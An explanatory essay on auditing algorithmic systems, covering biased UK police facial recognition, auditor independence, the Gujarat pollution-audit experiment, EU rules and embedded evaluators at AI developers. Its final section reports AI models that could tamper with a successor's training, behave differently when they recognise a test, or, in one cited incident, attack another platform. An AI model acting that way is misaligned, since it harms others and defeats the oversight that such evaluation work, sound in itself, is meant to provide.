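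Consumer products were abandoned faster than tools that organisations use on other people, who often do not know the tool exists. The hiring tool belongs to the slower group. Publicity could speed up abandonment. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although a pilot had been running for four years. Courts were much slower. After an algorithm cut the care budgets of disabled people in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

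Even successful campaigns seldom helped people the algorithm had already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not reconsider past decisions after abandoning an algorithm, and they knew of no employer that had re-screened rejected résumés. The A-level grades were an exception, because exam boards withdrew them all and used teachers' assessments instead. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

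Abandoning a system may not end its use, either. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program for predicting crime, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and continued to sell to other cities.

### How UK police kept using a system they knew was biased

A recent British case shows how a fault can persist after an independent test. Police across the UK run around 25,000 searches a month comparing images of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, a public measurement institute, says the search software was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

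The laboratory measured how often a search wrongly produced a match. At one of the lower settings, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

Police chiefs knew about the bias in their facial recognition software in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns only matches above a threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they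 were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

The police's operational concern was legitimate because some of the lost matches may have been correct. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many were correct, and some would have pointed to innocent people. The Home Office said in its defence that trained staff check every match by eye and look for other evidence before acting.

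That safeguard proved unreliable. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and that some acted without enough further checking. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that the inspectors also found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match.

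Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans people in real time, because of possible accuracy and bias problems. It did so before the regulator arrived to audit it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing one force's deployments is probably easier than pausing a national database that every force relies on. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that organisations had more trouble abandoning algorithms that other systems depended on.

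### What the principle requires in practice

The British test was independent and competent, but it had no rules for what had to happen after the laboratory found a problem. An auditor and auditee can agree on most of these rules before the audit begins.

They need a way to rank faults, so that the auditee does not spend months on trivial ones. For the hiring tool, a ranking might look like this:

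| Fault | Likelihood | Severity | Rank | Temporary measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects every application written with certain accessibility software | Certain for the people affected | Lost chance of a job | High | Staff read these applications | 14 days |
| Women with the same experience as men score slightly lower | Common | Some lose an interview | High | The supermarket stops using the cut-off score | 30 days |
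| The tool sometimes misreads dates, and staff usually notice | Occasional | Short delay | Low | None | Next update |

The first fault might affect only one applicant in a thousand. The fault would rank near the bottom if the auditor measured likelihood across all applicants, so the auditor should measure it within the group it affects.

A deadline needs a consequence, such as a duty to switch off the tool if the vendor misses it. Temporary measures also need protection from early removal. In the British case, the higher threshold was a reasonable temporary measure, but the users who found it inconvenient got it lifted. A better rule would let the auditee lift such a measure only after someone outside the organisation had confirmed the repair.

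Confirming a repair requires retesting the system under the conditions in which people use it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin in its updated product, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99%. The Home Office likewise says that its replacement algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This is reassuring only if the police use those settings, and the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold they were using for the old system.

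The test after a repair should include new cases, because a vendor can tune its product to the old ones. It should also cover every group, in case the repair has made another group's results worse. If the auditor designed the repair, someone else should do this test.

Auditors also need a body they can report to when an auditee ignores a finding. The ICO can fine a company, whereas the US standards institute can only publish its results and advice. The British government has promised an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). How much the watchdog helps to repair harm will depend largely on whether it can order a force to stop using a system.

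To repair harm already done, the supermarket should keep enough records to identify which applicants a fault affected. The audit plan should specify who will contact them and what remedy they will get, such as a new review by a person. Otherwise, the vendor can fix the tool while the applicants it wrongly rejected get no help.

### When to disclose a fault

Under coordinated disclosure, a procedure from computer security, the person who finds a weakness tells the company privately, gives it a limited time to respond, and then makes the weakness public even if the company hasn't fixed it. Buolamwini and Gebru did something similar. On 19 December 2017, they sent their results to the three companies they had audited, without telling any of them who the others were. The results and the companies' names became public 52 days later, on 9 February 2018.

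The private period before an audit is published gives the company time to correct mistakes in the audit and begin repairs. For security flaws, it also keeps attackers from learning about the weakness. Bias findings seldom need this protection, because outsiders can do little harm with the news that a hiring tool underrates women. Rejected applicants, however, could use the news to ask for another review. The private period should therefore usually be shorter for bias than for security flaws, unless applicants could exploit the fault, for example by using a phrase that always produces a high score.

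Regulators should learn of serious audit findings before the public does. Ministers knew about the bias in the police system by October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary records. The ICO learned of it only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025. In the statement, its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. If the laboratory had been obliged to send serious findings to the ICO immediately, a regulator with legal powers would already have known about the bias when the police lowered the threshold again.

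### Fixed checklists and open searches

All the rules above concern harms that an auditor has already found. Deciding how to look for harm is harder, because in that search harm mitigation conflicts with procedural regularity.

A fixed checklist lets the supermarket compare two vendors' tools, because every auditor calculates the same ratios in the same way. But the auditor will find only the harms that someone thought to list. An auditor could complete every calculation in New York's rules without learning that a tool marks down people who took a year off for cancer treatment. Raji and colleagues borrow an idea from aerospace to keep people from filling in a checklist mechanically. They recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking for a yes or no.

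In an open search, the auditor follows the evidence. They might read complaints, talk to store managers and rejected applicants, and try strange inputs. Birhane and colleagues describe researchers who held workshops with families and front-line workers to learn how child welfare algorithms affected them. Such work can uncover harms that no test of the software would reveal, though it can also distress the people who take part.

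When auditors can look anywhere, their results are hard to compare. Suppose one auditor finds three faults in a vendor's tool and another finds nine in a competitor's. The competitor's tool may be worse, or its auditor may have had more time or skill. The competitor may also have been more honest about its records, in which case it looks worse because it cooperated. An auditor who can look anywhere can also choose not to look somewhere, and procedural regularity is supposed to limit that kind of discretion.

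A sensible approach is to combine a fixed core that every auditor completes with an open part that varies between audits. Open searches can find new harms, and tests for those harms can then be added to the core, much as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined demographic differences after Gender Shades.

The main practical danger is that the open part will shrink. If the law requires only the core and the vendor pays a fixed fee, the auditor has little reason to do more than the core. The audit plan can guard against this by reserving hours for the open part, and the report can state how many hours the auditor spent, what records they saw and whom they interviewed. Readers can then compare effort across audits, even though they cannot compare the findings directly.

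It is also possible to estimate roughly how much a search missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered bugs. If two teams search the hiring tool separately, the estimated total number of faults is:

faults found by team one × faults found by team two / faults found by both

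If two audit teams find 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate is still more informative than a report that implies no faults remain.

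Vendors could object that an open search unfairly holds them responsible for harms that nobody had warned them about. One solution is to base the pass or fail verdict on the core alone, but require the vendor to repair serious faults found in the open part by a deadline. The vendor then faces a penalty only for leaving a known fault in place. A tool could still pass with a serious fault outside the core, so the auditor should publish any such fault next to the verdict.

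The combined design is better than either part alone, but it does not remove the conflict. Only the core gives a fair ranking of vendors, and vendors will put most of their effort into the tests they can predict. The core will also grow as auditors add tests for new harms, until someone has to decide which old tests to drop. A supermarket choosing between two hiring tools could compare their core scores in a few minutes, but it would have to read both reports to learn about the harms nobody had predicted.

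## Operational independence: what it means and what protects it

Operational independence means that the auditee has no influence over the audit's scope, method, findings or publication. In an open search, the auditor decides where to look, and a vendor that can influence that decision can steer the auditor away from its worst faults.

A vendor can spoil an audit by controlling any one of its scope, method, findings or publication. If it controls the scope, it can offer the auditor an old version of the hiring tool that few employers still use. If it controls the method, it can insist on test applications that its own staff wrote. If it controls the findings, it can soften the conclusion, and if it controls publication, it can pay for an honest report and never release it.

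Vendors of hiring software have had this kind of control. According to Raji and colleagues, Pymetrics took part in a "cooperative audit" in which it helped frame the auditors' questions. HireVue's auditor reviewed the documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

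### Money, impartiality and appearances

An auditor is financially independent if its income does not depend on the auditee. Financial and operational independence often go together, but either can exist without the other. If a vendor pays a university group its whole fee in advance, under a contract that lets the group choose its own tests and publish whatever it finds, the group has taken the vendor's money but the vendor cannot control the work. If a charity pays for the audit but the vendor decides which records the auditor may see, the auditor is financially independent but the vendor still controls the scope.

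In practice, whoever pays for an audit tends to gain control over it. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year may avoid a test that would be awkward for the client, even if nobody asks them to.

Impartiality means favouring no outcome. A trade union that wants the hiring tool banned could pay for an audit that the vendor cannot influence, but the union's auditor might not be impartial. The vendor's internal auditor might be impartial, but a manager could cancel the audit. Rejected applicants have no tie to the vendor but do have a stake in the result, so people disagree about whether they count as independent. A biased auditor can produce a sound audit if the procedure is open enough for others to check. This check is weaker when the auditee controls what the auditor sees, because a second auditor may see only the same selected evidence.

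IESBA (2024), the international board that writes accountants' ethics code, also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would make a reasonable and informed third party doubt the auditor's integrity or objectivity. Readers cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so they must rely on the circumstances.

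Passing this test takes more than looking independent in a press release, because the imagined third party knows all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. A consultancy with its own name and offices may look independent to job applicants, but it would fail the test if the vendor had a contractual right to edit its report.

### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

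IESBA sorts threats to accountants' judgement and ethics into five kinds. They apply to AI auditors with little change.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest might influence the auditor's judgement. For example, a consultancy auditing the hiring tool might hope to sell the vendor a much larger monitoring contract. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors produced lower-quality audits when clients were willing to buy other services from them later. Car emissions testers with more to sell were also more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standards. However, another study found that selling other services had no effect on the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

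A self-review threat is the risk that auditors will not properly evaluate earlier work by themselves or their colleagues. A firm might advise the vendor on which training data to remove, and a year later test whether the tool is biased. If it is, the firm has to report that its own advice failed.

An advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes the client's position so strongly that it compromises their objectivity. An auditor who told the city council that the hiring tool was fair would find it embarrassing to report the opposite the following year.

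A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship. After six years with the same engineers, an auditor may accept their explanation for missing data without checking it. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

An intimidation threat is pressure that deters the auditor from acting objectively. For example, the vendor might threaten to sue over trade secrets if the auditor publishes. Raji and colleagues report that Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and that Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been investigating it.

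Under the code, an accountant has to identify each threat, judge how serious it is, and deal with any that is not at an acceptable level by removing its cause, applying a safeguard, or declining the work. For example, an auditor who owns shares in the vendor can sell them, but one who designed the scoring rule should let someone else do the audit, because that involvement cannot be undone. IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) also includes revisions on using the work of outside experts, which take effect in December 2026 and are relevant to accountancy firms that hire AI specialists.

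The weakness of this approach is that the person with the conflict of interest must judge how serious it is. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot remain impartial, however honest they are. If so, changing who hires and pays auditors would be better than asking them to be more careful.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

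The old system had several safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

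The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a modified scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old scheme | Modified scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
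| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more |

The engineers who did these "back-checks" came from colleges that never audited this class of plant. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

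To calculate the bonus, the researchers scored each reading as follows:

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on a common scale. A score of 0 means the two readings match, and −0.5 means the auditor's reading was half a standard deviation too low. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

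### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The researchers also back-checked some plants in the old scheme, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose that range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

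Across all pollutants, audits under the old scheme overstated the share of readings within the limit by 28.8 percentage points. Audits under the modified scheme overstated it by 5.4 points, a reduction of 81%.

Better auditors do not explain the change, because the same firms, with the same training and professional duties, reported different results when the terms of their work changed. Some firms worked in both schemes at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the modified scheme.

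About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the modified scheme. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old scheme. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, but often not by enough to comply.

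The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

A related experiment suggests that inspecting plants more often is not enough to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes an experiment in which government inspectors roughly doubled their visits from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but in preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

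The researchers tentatively estimate that the modified audits cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and the estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a single package. With only 473 plants, they could not test each part separately and still get meaningful results. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

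The parts also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent readings. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do honest work if the fee does not cover the laboratory tests.

There is weaker evidence for two of the parts. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the modified scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after allowing for the trend. The timing suggests that the bonus caused the jump, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old scheme after a surprise back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

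Someone designing an AI audit should therefore be wary of copying only the easiest safeguards. The old system in Gujarat had certification and a three-year limit on tenure, both popular proposals for AI, but its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

### Pollution readings and AI audits

The incentives are similar in the two fields. The vendor of the hiring tool usually chooses and pays its auditor and can switch auditors the next year, and few outsiders check the result. If New York kept a central collection of its bias audits, a regulator could look for the same warning sign, an unusual number of impact ratios just above 0.8.

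A water sample contains the same amount of pollution whoever tests it, and auditors in Gujarat had standard procedures for measuring it. An AI auditor, by contrast, has to decide which groups to compare and which data to use, so two honest auditors could reach different answers. Back-checks are practical for the fixed core of an audit if the first auditor has kept a copy of the data and the version of the system they tested.

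Accuracy bonuses are much less suitable for the open search. Nobody knows the true number of faults in a hiring tool, so there is no correct answer to reward. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-checker could do damage, because an auditor who found an obscure fault would lose money if the back-checker missed it. The back-checker should instead verify that the reported faults are real and that the auditor did the work described in the report.

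Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the scheme could use. If only three firms could competently audit a complex AI system, each would soon become familiar with every vendor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, as AI auditors probably would.

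Finally, the Gujarat regulator punished the worst offenders. New York's bias audit law sets no pass mark, so an honest audit there does not lead to similar punishment. The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful, but weaker evidence that truthful AI audits would reduce harm.

### How other industries choose and pay auditors

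Gujarat's old arrangement was typical. Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor directly. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit systems, ten of which they class as third-party. The auditee chooses and pays a private auditor in six of those ten, and a public agency does the audit in the other four. The table gives some examples.

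| What the auditor examines | Who chooses and pays | Accreditation required? | Rotation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | The company | Yes | No |
| Organic food | The company | Yes | No |
| Company accounts | The company | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in California | The company | Yes | Yes |
| Nursing homes | The regulator, using public inspectors | No | No |

All six systems in which the auditee pays require an official body to accredit the auditor, and an auditor who does poor work can lose that accreditation. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning. An accreditation body for AI could do the same to an auditor who passed a hiring tool without running the tests.

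Accreditation also addresses competence, which independence does not guarantee. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues favour accreditation over compulsory government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

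The evidence on rotating auditors is also mixed. A new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, and one study found that companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after the partner in charge of the audit changed. But a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch, and at a large advertising platform, just learning where the data is could take a long time.

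The case against letting auditees choose their auditors is stronger. Car owners who can choose their inspector go to lenient ones, and stations that fail too many cars lose customers. Researchers have found similar pressures in credit ratings, supply chains and accounting. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. Like Brundage and colleagues, they propose an oversight board modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting, and many people think Andersen failed to stop Enron from overstating its profits because it feared losing such a lucrative client.

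Their comparison is limited because it draws selectively on many fields and treats public inspections as a kind of audit, although a government inspector works under different pressures from a private firm. A regulator that assigns auditors could also steer them, particularly if the government uses the system. Assigning auditors at random from a list of accredited firms would reduce this risk.

### When the auditor helps with the repair

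An auditor who finds that a hiring tool marks down people with gaps in their work history understands the fault better than anyone else, and more applicants lose interviews every week it goes unfixed. The principle of harm mitigation therefore favours letting the auditor help fix the tool. But if the same auditor returns the next year to judge whether the repair worked, they will be assessing their own work, which is known as a self-review threat.

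Selling repairs also gives the auditor a financial interest in the findings. An auditor might overlook faults to keep a valuable client, or exaggerate them to create more repair work.

A ban on all advice would go too far, because an auditor who reports that "the tool is biased" without explaining why is of little use to anyone. The auditor can describe the fault, show the evidence for its cause, and state what a repair must achieve. For the hiring tool, the report might say that equally qualified people must get the same score whether or not they have a gap. The vendor then designs the repair and remains responsible for it.

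The boundary is less clear when advice is very specific. If the auditor recommends deleting the question about career breaks, the tool may still infer breaks from job dates. The auditor would then have to report next year that their own recommendation had failed. This threatens their independence in the same way as reviewing software they wrote themselves, though to a lesser degree.

In an emergency, the auditor should help with the repair and leave the retest to a second auditor. The second auditor will cost money and need time to learn the system, but this is reasonable because the vendor can apply the temporary repair in the meantime. Both parties should agree on this rule before the audit starts. Otherwise, the vendor will be tempted to save money by keeping the first auditor, who already knows what result the vendor wants.

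### What European law requires of auditors

The European Union has put several of these protections into law for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including how it handles risks from the algorithms that select what users see.

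The Act limits the auditor's ties to the company in three ways:

- **Other services:** the auditor must not have provided non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them for 12 months afterwards.
- **Tenure:** the auditor may not have audited the company under these rules for more than ten consecutive years.
- **Fees:** the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

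The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) called for auditing to be separated from consulting, because auditors might give good results to protect their consultancy work. The final rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), goes some way towards this. Under it, the company should check whether a prospective auditor has provided services such as software consultancy, staff training, system maintenance or even a one-off test of content moderation for the company's internal use.

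The rule still leaves gaps. A firm that designed a platform's safety checks 13 months before the audit could meet the time limit, even if the platform still uses them. The rule covers only services related to the audited matters, and the Commission says it should not exclude firms that audit the platform's financial accounts. A firm could therefore have a large financial interest in pleasing the platform.

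The Act allows auditors to give limited advice on fixing problems. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to produce a plan for carrying them out, or to justify refusing and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The same auditor may judge the outcome the next year, so the Act permits a small self-review threat to get useful recommendations.

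Its rules on method and findings are strong on paper. The European Commission says companies should not use contracts or incentives to influence an auditor's tests, analysis or conclusions. The company and auditor must also attach their contract to the audit report, which helps readers find restrictions that a vendor might otherwise hide.

The main weakness is that the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and checks the auditor's independence itself. Even with a ban on fees that depend on the result, a company can still hire someone else after a negative opinion. A ten-year limit is also unlikely to solve the problem, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not.

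The company also influences the standard, so even an auditor who is free to choose every test could be measuring the company against a target that the company set. Under the Commission's rules, the auditor should base the audit criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

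### The case for closer cooperation

An auditor who keeps too much distance from a company may learn very little. Its engineers know where a system's records are, which tests they skipped and which results worried them. Research cited by Raji and colleagues links better financial audits to teams that know more about the client. In nursing homes, unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, but announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. On this view, a cooperative audit like the one at Pymetrics gives up some independence to get better evidence.

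An auditee can cooperate selectively. An analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory monitoring found that the accountancy firm's auditors had missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. HireVue also cooperated with its auditor, but the auditor saw documents for only one assessment. In both cases the auditee could decide how much the auditor would learn, though neither case shows that cooperation is useless.

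The law can require companies to cooperate with auditors. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give auditors access to data, premises and staff, and forbids them to influence the audit unduly. This answers much of the argument, because it separates helping the auditor from directing the audit.

Laws that compel a company to hand over documents cannot make its engineers volunteer their suspicions. Engineers may do so if they trust the auditor, and that trust takes time to develop. This is a good reason to let an auditor stay for several years, or to work on the company's premises, as some evaluators now do at AI developers. It does not justify letting the company choose the questions. The company's engineers can still suggest tests, provided that the auditor decides which ones to run, publishes the full list of suggestions, and interviews the engineers without their managers in the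 room.

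## How independence is arranged at the largest AI developers

Although anyone can test a hiring tool by sending it made-up applications, outsiders cannot test an AI model that its developer has not released. The developer holds all the evidence about such a model, which consists of training records, internal test results and what the staff have noticed. An auditor must accept the developer's terms to see this evidence, and those terms may limit what the auditor can examine or publish. Refusing the terms avoids these limits but leaves the auditor with much less evidence.

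In autumn 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic develops the Claude models and OpenAI develops ChatGPT. Both companies use the terms "evaluator" and "assessor" more often than "auditor", but the questions about independence are the same.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, explains why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage while the company uses it internally, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of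 a model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, has similarly widened its work. It began by measuring what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. An outsider with access only to the released product can learn little about how well a company monitors the agents it uses internally.

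Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic points out that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Its answer is to show the information to evaluators, who then share evidence and conclusions with the public.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access safely. Auditors could work at the company's premises or on monitored devices. They could also use a "clean team", as merging companies do, which sees the other side's secrets but stays out of decisions in which it could exploit them. The company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then tune its model to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion,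 as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

Access can compromise an auditor much as money can. An auditor who takes no fee may still hesitate to report an awkward finding if the company can revoke their access, just as a consultancy may hesitate because it hopes to keep its client. Changing who pays the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did, would not remove this pressure if the company still decided who got access.

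### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit report how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor had to take on trust. The costs in the table are very rough estimates, and the last column gives the position as Brundage and colleagues judged it in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and cost | Feasible when? |
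|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through a software interface, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
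| AAL-3, high | The full inner workings of every model, the training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus hardware tests and short-notice inspections of buildings | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

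An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and can spot an obvious mismatch between a company's policy and its documents. The auditor will probably miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and anything the company has deliberately hidden. At this level, an auditor could reasonably conclude that a three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion covers little of the rest of the company and goes out of date quickly.

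At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the version being examined is the one people use. This can reveal that the company reported only its best results, but it would not uncover a second model that the company never mentioned.

To find a hidden model, an AAL-3 auditor would add up how a company has used its computing power, a method called compute accounting. If the records explain only 80% of the work the company's chips have done, the auditor should ask about the rest. An AAL-4 auditor would also assume that the company may be trying to falsify the accounts. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

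Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both depend on research that still needs funding.

The levels also set rules on independence. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. An AAL-2 auditor must have several sources of income and observe a cooling-off period when moving between the industry and audit work. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the auditee.

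Requiring more independence as the stakes rise is sensible, but a single level may not show that an audit is strong on independence and weak on access, or the reverse. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it already meets the AAL-3 rule on payment, however little access a company gives it. Another auditor might have full access but get all its income from the company it audits. An audit report should therefore describe access and independence separately, even if it also gives a level.

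### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He based this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR, and six METR staff now work at the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. However, it can insist on redacting certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

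Three reviews METR published that autumn show how greater access changed what readers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the company's check.

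The other two reviews came out on 5 November and drew on extensive private data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Redactions therefore withheld more from the public after METR gained deeper access than they had when Anthropic held a veto, probably because METR had seen much more confidential material.

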